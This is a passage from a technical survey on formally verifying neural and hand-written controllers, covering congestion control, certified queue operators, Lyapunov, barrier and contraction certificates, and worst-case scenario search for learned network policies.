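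Amir and colleagues then proved a version of the second requirement with k = 1, in about 20 minutes. They assumed that each four-second segment takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, and checked values in steps of 0.1 seconds. Their formal postcondition is weaker than the original requirement. It requires only that the highest bitrate is never the policy's first choice, so a policy that always picked the second-highest would satisfy it.

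A general proof can add a lot to a counterexample, as it did for DeepRM, a neural network that assigns jobs to computers in a cluster. DeepRM sees a queue of five jobs and either starts one or waits. The first version of whiRL found states in which DeepRM tried to start a job when no processor or memory was free, but these could have been rare mistakes.

whiRL 2.0 replaced the exact resource levels with the full range of possible values, a technique called abstraction. It proved within seconds that whenever all five jobs are identical, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the cluster is. The apparent mistakes were therefore the policy's normal behaviour. The same proof explains why DeepRM passed the requirement to start a small job when resources are free: it would have done so anyway.

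### Adding the path

whiRL cannot bound delay or utilisation because its model has no link or queue. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) presents CCAC, a tool that models the path in detail but pairs it with a hand-written algorithm instead of a learned policy.

The model describes a run with two curves. A(t) is the total amount of data that has arrived at the link by time t, and S(t) is the total that the link has served. The path follows Arun's model, in which an adversary may add up to D of delay to a link of rate C. As long as the queue never empties, this means

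C × (t − D) ≤ S(t) ≤ C × t.

If the queue empties, the link misses a chance to send, and both limits fall by the amount it could have sent. These limits allow for batching and also for a token bucket filter, which saves up unused capacity and later lets a burst through.

Even this simple rule leaves a sender very uncertain about the link's capacity. On a busy link with C = 1 packet per millisecond and D = 50 milliseconds, the path may serve from 0 to 100 packets in 50 milliseconds. Over 500 milliseconds the range is 450 to 550, so the sender needs about ten round trips of 50 milliseconds to estimate the capacity to within 10%.

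Requirements on the whole connection become statements about the curves. Utilisation of at least 90% over a period T means

S(T) − S(0) ≥ 0.9 × C × T.

If no packets are lost, a queueing delay of at most d means that A(t − d) ≤ S(t) at every time t, so by time t the link has served everything that had arrived by time t − d. The solver Z3 searches for curves that fit both the path model and the algorithm but violate the requirement. According to Arun and colleagues, the constraints belong to a decidable logic, so Z3 returns "unknown" only when it runs out of time. Each query covers a fixed number of round trips. Extending a result to an endless connection also requires showing that each period ends in a state from which the same argument can start again.

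Arun and colleagues modelled three hand-written algorithms, including Copa. Agarwal and colleagues report that CCAC found paths on which Copa's utilisation becomes arbitrarily low. This can happen because Copa's target rate is inversely proportional to the queueing delay it measures. For example, suppose the path lets one packet through immediately and holds every later packet for 50 milliseconds. The sender then measures at least 50 milliseconds of queueing delay even when the queue is empty, so its rate has a fixed upper limit. The faster the link, the smaller the share of its capacity the sender can use.

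### Rules with proven performance

Agarwal and colleagues use such path models to design algorithms as well as to test them. Their program, CCmatic, uses Z3 to alternate between two searches. The first proposes a congestion control rule, and the second looks for a path on which the rule misses its targets for utilisation, delay or loss. If the second search finds such a path, the first must find a rule that meets the targets on that path as well. The process succeeds when the second search finds no failing path. If the first search runs out of candidates, no rule of the permitted form meets the targets.

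Agarwal and colleagues make the search manageable by identifying actions that every successful rule must take and an amount of information that is provably enough to choose a rate. The necessary actions are the two probes described earlier, for spare capacity and for a hidden queue. No rule that omits these probes can guarantee both high utilisation and low delay on every path in the model, so the lemmas behind them are also impossibility results. The same limits apply to a neural policy, because the argument depends only on what the sender can observe.

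Later work extends such guarantees to several senders sharing a link. *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presents a hand-written rule that provably limits unfairness even when delays fluctuate. Its Linux implementation closely matched the predicted bounds, which suggests that these path models can be accurate enough for real software.

### What stops the same proof for a neural policy

An engineer could in principle replace the hand-written rule in CCAC with a neural network, but the computation would be much harder. The version of Aurora in whiRL has a single hidden layer of 48 neurons, and the first version of the tool took hours on seven or eight copies, even without a path model. Canopy's policy has 512 hidden neurons, so a single decision involves more ReLUs than eight copies of that Aurora. The whiRL experiments used one processor thread, and solvers have improved since 2021, but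 a utilisation proof may have to cover ten or more round trips.

Another problem is that neural network verifiers mostly accept linear or piecewise-linear constraints. Aurora's latency ratio divides one measured quantity by another, and Orca's formula raises 2 to the power of the network's output. Eliyahu and colleagues had a similar problem with Pensieve, where throughput and download time depend on each other nonlinearly, and avoided it by fixing one of the two. An engineer could over-approximate these functions with straight lines, but the resulting bounds would be looser.

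Invariants are also harder to find for a trained network than for a hand-written rule, whose designer knows what each stored variable means and can guess which relation between the variables persists. Synthesis requires an even larger search, because a network like the one in whiRL has about 1,500 weights and biases, while a hand-written rule may have only a few adjustable constants.

Even with unlimited computing power, verifying an existing policy would probably produce a counterexample, because nothing in its training forces it to make these probes after every possible history. It is probably more realistic to prove the guarantee for a simpler object and restrict the neural network so that it inherits it.

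### Certifying the executed action

One such approach leaves the neural network unverified. In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) place a program called the certified operator between a controller and the equipment that forwards packets. At every tick, the controller proposes how much traffic to send from each queue and how much to drop. The operator executes the closest action that satisfies its constraints, so the guarantee doesn't depend on where the proposal came from.

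The underlying model is a queue of length q that receives a packets and removes s packets per tick:

q(t+1) = max(0, q(t) + a(t) − s(t)).

If the operator knows an upper limit A on arrivals (an envelope), it can keep the queue below a cap Q by requiring

s(t) ≥ q(t) + A − Q.

A second constraint requires the operator to remove at least A + ε packets whenever the queue exceeds a threshold, so the queue shrinks by at least ε.

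Suppose the queue holds 80 packets, up to 40 more may arrive, and the cap is 100. The first constraint requires removing 20 packets. If the threshold is 70 and ε is 5, the second requires removing 45. If the link can send only 35 packets in this tick and the configuration allows 5 drops, the operator can remove only 40, which is 5 too few. It then reports the tick as infeasible, takes a fallback action, and records the shortfall.

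Bilal and colleagues also use the second constraint to derive a limit on the long-run average queue length. This limit can be very loose: for the single queue above, with at most 60 removals per tick, it is 1,630 packets, although the cap already keeps the queue below 100. The limit is useful mainly where no cap applies.

The framework is compositional because the upper limit on the traffic one device sends becomes the envelope for the next. If traffic never returns to a device it has left, one pass through the network sets all the limits. If it can return, the limits depend on each other, and calculating them requires a small-gain condition. For example, suppose each extra packet in a device's arrival limit adds at most 0.4 packets to the returning traffic, a gain of 0.4. An outside limit of 60 packets then leads to a returning limit of 40, since 0.4 × (60 + 40) = 40. With a gain of 1 or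 more, the limits may grow without end.

All these guarantees depend on four conditions. The operator must have found a feasible action, arrivals must stay within the envelope, the operator's upper bound on the queue must be correct, and the scheduler must deliver at least a stated fraction of the service requested. The conditions on arrivals and the scheduler may rest on statistics. When no contract limits traffic, Bilal and colleagues suggest setting the envelope from a high percentile of recent arrivals plus a margin, but a new burst can exceed it. The operator can record such a breach only after the traffic has arrived.

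They tested the design in a Python simulation. With a controller designed to starve some queues, the operator greatly reduced the longest delays and restored throughput. It barely affected well-behaved controllers. With 128 queues, certification took an average of 37 microseconds of each one-millisecond tick. The simulation did not include a real packet scheduler, so it could not measure how much of the requested service a real scheduler would deliver.

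The framework suits a router or gateway that can measure its own queue. An Internet sender running Aurora or Orca cannot see the queue its packets join, so it could not run the operator for it. Dropped packets also count as removals, so a router can meet its cap by dropping packets, leaving the sender to repair the losses.

### Deriving a one-step property from a contract

A contract-based proof verifies the neural network only for a single decision. The engineer first proves that any controller whose actions stay within certain limits, called a control envelope, keeps the system safe for all time. The engineer then turns the envelope into a property of a single decision and checks the network against it. VerSAILLE uses envelopes proved safe in the proof assistant KeYmaera X and has been demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance. Sirman and colleagues describe it as the closest precedent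 for their work.

Sirman and colleagues apply the idea to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Their network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the current concentration c, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In their model, the effect of a dose rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is proportional to the dose, so a dose f(c) raises the concentration by at most K × f(c). If k_a is the absorption rate, k_e the elimination rate and V the volume of distribution, then

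K = k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e t*) − e^(−k_a t*)), with t* = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e),

where t* is the time from dose to peak. The one-step property is

c + K × f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c between 0 and C_safe.

The proof for all time uses induction on the number of doses. Doses are at least t* apart, so when a new dose is due, all earlier ones have passed their peak and their contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most K × f(c), so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

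K is a constant for each patient and the property is linear in the dose, so the network verifier, Marabou, doesn't need to handle the exponentials. Marabou checks the property for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks the induction, and a language called Vehicle translates one specification for both tools. But Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

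The theorem is also limited because its total includes only doses that the controller has given. Drug already in the blood affects the first decision but is then left out of the calculation, so from the second dose onwards the theorem covers only patients who started with none. A network that always gave a negligible dose would satisfy the property, like the window that never changes. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

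A contract for congestion control would face the same trade-off between safety and performance. Suppose an engineer knows that a link's capacity never falls below C_min. Once the queue settles, queueing delay is at most d if every decision satisfies

W ≤ C_min × (R_min + d),

where W is the window and R_min the minimum round trip. This is a property of one decision that existing verifiers could check. With C_min = 0.5 packets per millisecond and R_min = d = 50 milliseconds, the largest permitted window is 50 packets. That fills a link of 1 packet per millisecond, but on a link ten times as fast it uses only 10% of the capacity. To do better, the contract would have to let the window grow as the sender gathers evidence of higher capacity, and then prove that the evidence remains reliable when the capacity changes.

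## Lyapunov, barrier and contraction certificates trained with the controller

Control theorists can prove claims about endless runs of a closed loop without unrolling them. The proof uses a function V that assigns a number to every state. If V satisfies a suitable inequality between each state and the next, the claim about the whole run follows by induction. The verifier then only has to check that inequality over the states, which involves one copy of the policy instead of one per decision.

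### A queue that has to drain

Let q be the queueing delay in milliseconds, and suppose that two facts hold whatever the path does:

- if q is above 20, the next delay is at most q − 2;
- if q is 20 or less, the next delay is at most q + 5.

The range from 0 to 25 milliseconds is then an invariant set, because a delay of 20 or less leads to at most 25, and a delay between 20 and 25 leads to at most 23. A delay of 60 milliseconds has to fall by 35 to reach the range, so at 2 per step it enters within 18 steps. The function V is the delay.

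Both facts combine a property of the policy with an assumption about the network path. Suppose the minimum round trip is 50 milliseconds, no packets are lost and the queue settles between decisions. While the link is busy, the round trip is then 50 + q = W/C, where q is the queueing delay, W is the window and C is the capacity. Suppose also that the policy cuts the window by at least 5% when the queueing delay is above 20 milliseconds and raises it by at most 5% otherwise, and that the capacity falls by at most 2% per step. When the queueing delay is above 20 milliseconds, each step multiplies the round trip by at most 0.95/0.98, which shortens it by at least 2.1 milliseconds. When the queueing delay is 20 milliseconds or less, the round trip is at most 70 milliseconds, and one step can raise it to at most 70 × 1.05/0.98 = 75 milliseconds.

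A neural network verifier can check the two requirements on the window, since each concerns a single decision. The proof also assumes that the capacity falls by at most 2% per step, which the verifier cannot check. Under this assumption, the capacity can halve over 35 steps but not in one. If it halved in one step when the delay was 25 milliseconds, the delay would jump to 92.5 milliseconds even though the policy cut its window. If the capacity fell by 6% at every step, the queue would keep growing despite the cuts.

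The certificate also bounds only the delay, so a policy that cuts its window by 5% at every decision satisfies both requirements even though it ends up using almost none of the link's capacity.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function proves that the loop settles at a particular state x*, its equilibrium. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the conditions are

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x) for every other x.

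V behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If V and g are continuous, the conditions prove asymptotic stability, which means that runs that start close enough to x* stay close and converge to it.

The last condition sets no deadline, because the decreases may become smaller and smaller. An example by Li and colleagues asks for more. It requires V to fall by 10% per step, with a tolerance of one millionth:

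V(g(x)) < 0.9 V(x) + 0.000001.

Applying this repeatedly shows that V shrinks geometrically until it is close to 0.00001. The tolerance is needed because the decrease vanishes at the equilibrium, and a verifier that uses approximate bounds cannot confirm a strict inequality arbitrarily close to that point. Other tools leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium for the same reason. The proof then shows at best that the state comes close to the equilibrium and stays close, not that it converges.

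Engineers usually verify the decrease of the Lyapunov function V only on a bounded region X. A run that starts in X may still leave it, because the next state can have a lower V but lie outside X, where nobody has checked the condition. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) therefore take a larger box that contains every successor of a state in X. Let c* be the lowest value of V in the part of that box outside X. A run that starts in X with V below c* cannot leave X, because V would have to rise. The certified set is therefore {x ∈ X : V(x) < c*}, and it lies inside the region of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to the equilibrium.

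This set can be much smaller than X. In one experiment, X was a square with an area of 576, and the best type of certificate covered an average area of 132, or 23%.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function proves that the loop never reaches an unsafe state, without requiring it to settle anywhere. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use the version for continuous time, in which the state changes at a rate f(x). A function B is a barrier certificate if

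- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The product in the third condition is the rate at which B changes along the run. For the run to get from an initial state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise through zero, but B is falling at every state where it equals zero.

When a controller acts in discrete steps, the state can jump over this boundary. In the queue example, the barrier is B(q) = q − 25. Suppose delays of 20 or less could rise by 10 milliseconds per step instead of 5. A delay of exactly 25 would still fall, so a check at the boundary would pass, but a delay of 19 could jump to 29. In discrete time, the verifier therefore has to show that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(g(x)) ≤ 0 throughout the safe set.

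Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two kinds of certificate to prove that a run reaches a goal and avoids all unsafe states on the way. With constants α > β and ε > 0, they require

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state;
- V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

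V starts at or below β and keeps falling, so it never reaches α. If V has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the run must reach the goal. The fixed decrease also implies a maximum number of decisions, but when ε is small, that maximum is too large to be useful. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 0.0000001, so V could take ten million decisions to fall from 1 to 0. In simulation, most of their controllers reached the goal in 50 to 60 decisions.

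### Contraction

A contraction certificate proves that the distance between two runs of the same loop shrinks exponentially. In the toy loop of the previous section, a delay of x milliseconds is followed by a delay of x/2 + 5 + d, where d is the effect of other traffic. If two runs start at 8 and 12 milliseconds and have the same disturbances, they are 4 milliseconds apart, then 2, then 1. Contraction is useful for following a planned trajectory because every other run converges to the plan if the plan is itself a possible run of the loop.

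The general condition uses a matrix M(x), called a metric, that defines how to measure short distances near x. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed-loop rate f, Ṁ the rate at which M changes along the run, and c a positive rate of convergence. The condition is

M J + Jᵀ M + Ṁ + 2cM ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. With one state variable and M = 1, this reduces to J ≤ −c. The distance d between two runs x and x′ then satisfies

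d(x(t), x′(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) d(x(0), x′(0)).

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) points out that this holds only while both runs, and the shortest path between them under the metric, stay inside the region where the condition holds. The condition does not keep them there. It also doesn't depend on whether the runs converge to a good state, so a loop that drives every queue to a delay of 200 milliseconds is contracting.

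### Dissipativity

The Lyapunov condition describes a loop that nothing disturbs. A sender on a shared link never has such a loop, because other traffic keeps changing the queue. Dissipativity measures how well a controller performs under disturbances. It uses a function V ≥ 0, here called a storage function, and requires for every number of steps K that

V(x_K) − V(x_0) ≤ Σ s(d_k, e_k),

where the sum runs over the first K steps, d_k is the disturbance and e_k is an output that the engineer wants to keep small. The function s, the supply rate, expresses the performance requirement. A common choice is s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖². Because V is never negative, the condition then gives

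Σ ‖e_k‖² ≤ γ² Σ ‖d_k‖² + V(x_0).

The energy (sum of squares) of the output is at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance, plus a term that depends on the starting state. The verifier only has to check V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ s at each step, because summing these inequalities cancels every V except the first and the last.

In the toy loop, let e be the deviation from the target of 10 milliseconds. The next deviation is e/2 + d. With V = 2e² and γ = 2, the change in V is

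2(e/2 + d)² − 2e² = 4d² − e² − ½(e − 2d)².

The last term is never positive, so the inequality holds for every e and d. No smaller γ would work, because a constant disturbance of 1 millisecond eventually holds the delay exactly 2 milliseconds off target. The bound applies to the total, so it permits a large deviation at one step if the others are small.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) also require the certified set to be invariant, and both conditions to hold for every real system that differs from the model by no more than a stated amount. They call this robust dissipativity. In one experiment, an unknown effect may add or subtract up to 25% of the torque the controller applies. This covers a motor that always delivers only 75% of the intended torque as well as one whose error keeps changing.

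### Searching for counterexamples

A suitable V for a neural policy is hard to write by hand, so researchers train V as a second network. Most methods that train both networks together adapt Ouroboros's single-network loop, which adds counterexamples to the training data. They start with a reasonably good controller from reinforcement learning or a simpler design. They then train the controller and V on sampled states with a loss such as max(0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ), which penalizes any state where V falls by less than a margin δ. The counterexamples come from a quick search during training, the verifier's check of the whole region afterwards, or both.

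Training the controller along with the certificate matters because the controller causes some of the violations. If it drives the closed-loop system around a cycle, no function of the state can decrease at every step.

Mandal and colleagues applied this loop in 2024 to a spacecraft that docks with another in two dimensions. The state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the speed limit tightens as the spacecraft approaches. One controller trained by reinforcement learning alone, with two layers of 32 neurons, docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of them. Verifying a docking manoeuvre by unrolling it would have required about 50 copies of the network, which the researchers considered too many for the verifiers of the time.

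They tried to train plain certificates for five starting regions of increasing size, with five attempts per region and a limit of 12 hours per attempt. Only one attempt succeeded, on the smallest region. They then used filtering, which fixed the values of V in the goal and unsafe states by a simple rule instead of training V to be low in the goal and high in the unsafe states. This left the network less to learn and the verifier less to check. Filtered certificates did much better, and worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis.

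To cover more distant starting positions, they chained several controllers, each with its own certificate. The first takes the spacecraft from a small region to the goal. The region that its certificate proves safe then becomes part of the goal for the second controller, which starts further out, and so on. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis and took a little over 5.7 hours in total.

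Building a condition into the shape of V can also simplify the problem. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test a network for which

V(x) = ½ ‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the equilibrium is at 0 and the construction of G ensures that it stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V is therefore positive away from the equilibrium whatever the weights, and the verifier has to check only the decrease. The two factors also control the shape of the certified set, whose longest radius is at most ν/μ times its shortest. Since the certified set has to fit inside a square, a rounder one can cover more of it.

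Because joint training from random weights often fails, the method first trains the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then trains the certificate V for that controller, and finally trains both together. The verifier is a mixed-integer program that checks the region cell by cell. If the proof succeeds, the verifier checks successive rings around the region, without retraining, until one fails.

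On a pendulum that a motor must balance upright, this structured V certified an average area of 132 before the expansion and 821 after it, compared with 60 and 324 for a simple quadratic function. The whole process took about four minutes. On a model of a vehicle following a circular path, the structured V certified a slightly larger area before the expansion, but the quadratic function certified more than twice as much area after it. A more flexible certificate is not always better, because the network learned the certificate's shape only from states in and around the original region.

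### Better controllers or better proofs

Junnarkar and colleagues also balanced a pendulum, and their results separate the effect of training from that of the verifier. Their controller has two internal variables, so the closed loop has four states. The table gives the area certified for an energy bound, in the plane of angle and angular velocity, under disturbances of up to 10% of the motor's maximum torque.

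| Controller and storage function | Verification method | Certified area | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | linear matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| Initial | α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Initial controller, trained storage function | α,β-CROWN | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| Both trained | α,β-CROWN | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

The method in the first row replaces the sine in the pendulum's dynamics and the limit on the motor's torque with simple ranges that contain them. This makes the problem quick to solve but allows behaviour that the real pendulum cannot show. Checking the same controller and storage function with α,β-CROWN, which handles the nonlinear functions directly, enlarged the certified area by a factor of 51. Training both networks enlarged it by a further factor of 1.5. With an uncertain motor instead of a disturbance, the corresponding factors were 7.6 and 1.35. An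 engineer whose certified area is too small should therefore try a tighter verifier before retraining the controller.

The energy bound is loose. Junnarkar and colleagues set γ = 100, so under a constant disturbance at the limit of 0.075 newton-metres, the bound allows a root-mean-square output of 7.5, with angles in radians and velocities in radians per second. A pendulum hanging still, straight down, has an output of 3.14. In this case the invariant set probably constrains the pendulum more than the energy bound does.

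The areas from the two pendulum studies are not comparable because the studies allow different amounts of torque. Both pendulums weigh 0.15 kilograms and are half a metre long, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli allow 6 newton-metres, about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, while Junnarkar and colleagues allow 0.75, which is barely enough. Both studies certify a model that advances in fixed time steps, with a simple approximation of the motion in between.

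### Training on certified bounds

The alternative is to train with the bound loss described earlier, where a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do this for barrier functions. At each training step they compute a lower bound on B over the unsafe states and an upper bound over the initial states, and penalize the lower bound if it is negative and the upper bound if it is positive.

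The third condition is harder because it applies only where B is zero, and those states change whenever training changes B. Kranzlmüller and colleagues repeatedly split the state space and discard the parts where the bounds on B exclude zero. On each remaining part, they bound B's rate of change and penalize the rate if it could be zero or more. Once all three penalties are zero, B is a valid certificate and needs no separate verification.

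The new method produced a certificate in every run on 13 systems with 2 to 9 state variables, with ten runs per system. Average times ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. On an eight-dimensional system, the new method took 1 second, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, took 48 seconds and succeeded in only 8 of 10 runs. The paper's results show FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, in one case taking 0.1 seconds against 19, although the paper describes it as consistently slower.

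The perfect success rate also depends on choosing the network and the splitting settings separately for each system. On the system that took 19 seconds, the researchers tried 12 other combinations, with success rates from 0% to 90%. The dynamics in all these tests are fixed, so the method trains a certificate but no controller. In principle the same loss could train a controller too, because the policy would become part of f.

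Harapanahalli and colleagues do train a controller on certified bounds, together with a contraction metric. The way they write the condition matters as much as the method that bounds it. With a single state variable and M = Θ², the contraction condition has two equivalent forms:

2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ² ≤ 0 and 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)) ≤ 0.

Suppose that c = 0.5, Θ is between 0.5 and 1, its rate of change Θ̇ is between −2 and −1.5, and J is between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for the first form and −5 to 0 for the second, factored form, so only the second proves contraction. The factored form combines J and Θ̇ before multiplying by Θ, which preserves more of the dependence between the terms.

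With n state variables, the bounds form an n × n matrix in which each entry has a range. For ten variables, checking every combination of extreme entries would take 2^100 checks. An older result in matrix theory shows that 2^n of these combinations, or 1,024 for ten variables, are enough to find the worst case exactly, and a graphics processor can check them in parallel. The number still doubles with each extra variable, so 30 variables, the number of inputs in whiRL's version of Aurora, would take about a billion checks for each piece of the region.

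The model's ten state variables are the position, velocity, thrust and three angles of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The certified region extends 10 metres in each direction from its centre and includes speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop graphics card. It started with a region one hundredth as wide and enlarged the region each time the loss reached zero. The certified rate of 0.1 per second means the distance between two runs halves about every seven seconds.

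The guarantee for following a planned path covers much smaller starting errors than the size of the region suggests, because the drone has to stay inside the region. Under a simple test from Harapanahalli and colleagues, if a ball of radius R around every point of the path fits inside the region, the guarantee covers starting errors of up to R/√50, where 50 comes from the limits they place on the metric. The tilt limit of 22.5 degrees is 0.39 radians, so R is at most 0.39 and the permitted error is at most 0.056, or less than 6 centimetres if the whole error is in position. The exact range under the learned metric may be larger, but it is hard to compute.

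In simulation the drone did much better than this, converging to the path from random starting points throughout the region, up to 10 metres from the centre along each axis, even in runs that temporarily left the region. This is encouraging, but it is test evidence rather than proof. The certificate also places no limit on the control inputs, so it may rely on the drone changing its thrust or angles faster than a real one could.

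The following table compares the five studies.

| Study | System | States | What the certificate proves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | docking spacecraft | 4 | reaches the goal and avoids unsafe states | 5.7 hours for five stages |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | pendulum, vehicle | 2 | approaches the equilibrium | 4 minutes for the pendulum |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | pendulum with a controller that has memory | 4 | bounded output energy | 32 minutes |
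| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 13 test systems without a controller | 2–9 | avoids unsafe states | 0.5–19 seconds |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | quadrotor | 10 | runs converge while inside the region | 11 minutes |

The times come from different computers and problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Searching for counterexamples is quick because it only evaluates the networks at individual states, but the final proof can take much longer than the training. For Junnarkar and colleagues, joint training took 6 minutes and verification took 26. Training on bounds instead spreads the work of verification over every training step, and the loss may never reach zero if the bounds are too loose.

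### When the dynamics come from data

All these proofs assume that f or g is known. If an engineer learns the dynamics from measurements instead, the proof applies to the learned model, and someone must still establish how that model relates to the real system.

In the most favourable case, the engineer knows which functions can appear in the dynamics and lacks only their coefficients. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, write the dynamics as f(x, u) = A Z(x, u), where u is the control input, Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. They record the state, the input and the rate of change at several moments and collect them in matrices that satisfy X₁ = A Z₀. If the rows of Z₀ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many recordings as functions, then

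A = X₁ Z₀†,

where Z₀† is the right inverse of Z₀. With exact measurements, the identified model is the real system, and a Lyapunov proof for one is a proof for the other. The list may contain functions that turn out to be irrelevant, but if it omits one that matters, the proof concerns a different system.

Because real measurements contain errors, Hu and colleagues also give a robust version, in which the Lyapunov condition must hold for every matrix A consistent with the data. This version still has to assume a limit on the errors, because that limit determines which matrices are consistent. Their method also covers the region near the equilibrium, which other verifiers leave out. A solver checks the condition everywhere except in a small ball around the equilibrium, and an analysis of the linearized system proves stability inside the ball.

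Without a list of functions, one can train a neural network as the model and allow for its errors. If the model's prediction is wrong by at most η, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the real system is stable as long as V falls by more than Lη at every step of the model. If the model in the queue example predicts the next delay to within 0.5 milliseconds, long queues are only guaranteed to drain by at least 1.5 milliseconds per step, and short ones may grow by 5.5. The invariant range widens to 25.5 milliseconds, and a queue at 60 enters it within 23 steps instead of 18. The proof fails if the error can reach 2 milliseconds or more. For a network path, bounding the model's error would again require a limit on how suddenly the capacity can change.

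A similar argument extends a check at sampled states to the states between them. If V falls by a margin m at one state, and the size of the fall changes by at most L per unit of distance, then V also falls everywhere within a distance m/L of that state. But the samples have to cover the whole region, and even ten values for each of the quadrotor's state variables would make 10 billion samples.

Probabilistic certificates avoid this growth by allowing a small share of violations. About 13,800 random samples without a violation are enough to show that fewer than 0.1% of states violate the decrease condition, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, however many variables the state has. The samples must be new, because the certificate was fitted to the training samples. Mandal and colleagues note that several methods learn certificates from data without verifying them, expecting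 violations to disappear as the data grow, and that these methods give no rigorous guarantee.

A bound on the share of states where V does not fall is also much weaker than it looks, because the loop does not visit states at random. A run may be drawn into the 0.1% of states where V does not fall and stay there. Even if the state at each step were distributed like the samples, adding up a 0.1% chance over 1,000 steps would only bound the chance of reaching such a state at 100%. Sampling complete runs avoids this problem, but that is ordinary statistical testing and does not use V.

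## Searching for worst cases and guarding the policy while it runs

None of the proofs so far bounds the queueing delay or utilisation of a neural congestion controller on a real Internet path. An engineer who wants to deploy one anyway can search for conditions under which it performs badly, and can add a guard, which is a separate program that checks the policy's actions and changes some of them before they take effect.

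### Searching for avoidable losses

A search for the lowest possible reward tends to find dead links, on which every controller does badly. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search for high regret instead, which is the reward a controller missed compared with the best alternative under the same conditions. Their tool, REGUARD, represents a scenario e as a sequence of conditions, such as a link's bandwidth, loss and delay in each interval. If J(π; e) is the expected total reward of policy π in scenario e, the regret is

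R(e) = max J(π′; e) − J(π; e),

where the maximum is over a set of reference policies π′. The engineer can exclude unrealistic scenarios, for example by limiting packet loss or how fast the capacity changes. A second reinforcement-learning agent then builds scenarios step by step, with the regret as its reward.

The researchers tested three learned policies: the video controller Pensieve, a load balancer called Park that assigns jobs to ten servers, and Sage, a congestion controller trained on recorded runs of hand-written algorithms. Sage's reference is whichever of Cubic, BBR and NewReno (an older loss-based algorithm) does best in the scenario. Each algorithm runs on its own copy of an emulated link, and REGUARD changes all the copies at the same time.

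In the scenarios REGUARD found, Sage fell short of the reference by 63.8% on average, compared with 40.7% in random scenarios and 1.7% on ordinary traces. Park's gap in completion time was 43.5%, compared with 7.1% in the scenarios found by the best rival search method and 0.3% on ordinary traces. Pensieve's gap was about seven times as large in REGUARD's scenarios as in random ones.

The scenarios also show how the policies failed. When one link's capacity fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took about nine seconds to regain half its former size, while BBR took 50 milliseconds. Park sent 76% of jobs to a single slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions.

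The size of these losses depends on the reward. Sage's reward in each interval is 0.60 times the share of capacity used, plus 0.25 times the minimum round-trip time divided by the current one, minus a penalty for packet loss. Without packet loss, a controller that fills the link but makes round-trip times ten times as long scores 0.625. One that leaves 90% of the link idle and builds no queue scores 0.31. An operator who mainly carries video calls might prefer the second outcome, so a high regret for Sage doesn't always mean it served the traffic worse.

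Pensieve's figure is harder to interpret. It compares Pensieve with an oracle that knows the bandwidth for the next few video segments, so no real controller could close the gap completely. Some scenarios are also close to outages. In the largest mismatch, Pensieve chose a bitrate of 4,300 kilobits per second and the oracle chose 300, while the link carried 1 kilobit per second. If the link stayed that slow, a four-second segment would take almost five hours to download at Pensieve's bitrate and 20 minutes at the oracle's. The difference in regret is very large even though both downloads would be useless to a viewer.

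### Attacks on Orca and Canopy

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested Orca and Canopy against hand-written algorithms. For each controller, they used reinforcement learning to train an adversary whose reward rose as the controller used less of the link. They also penalised the adversary if average queueing delay fell below its level without an attack. Otherwise it could succeed by making the controller more cautious, which lowers utilisation but also shortens the queue.

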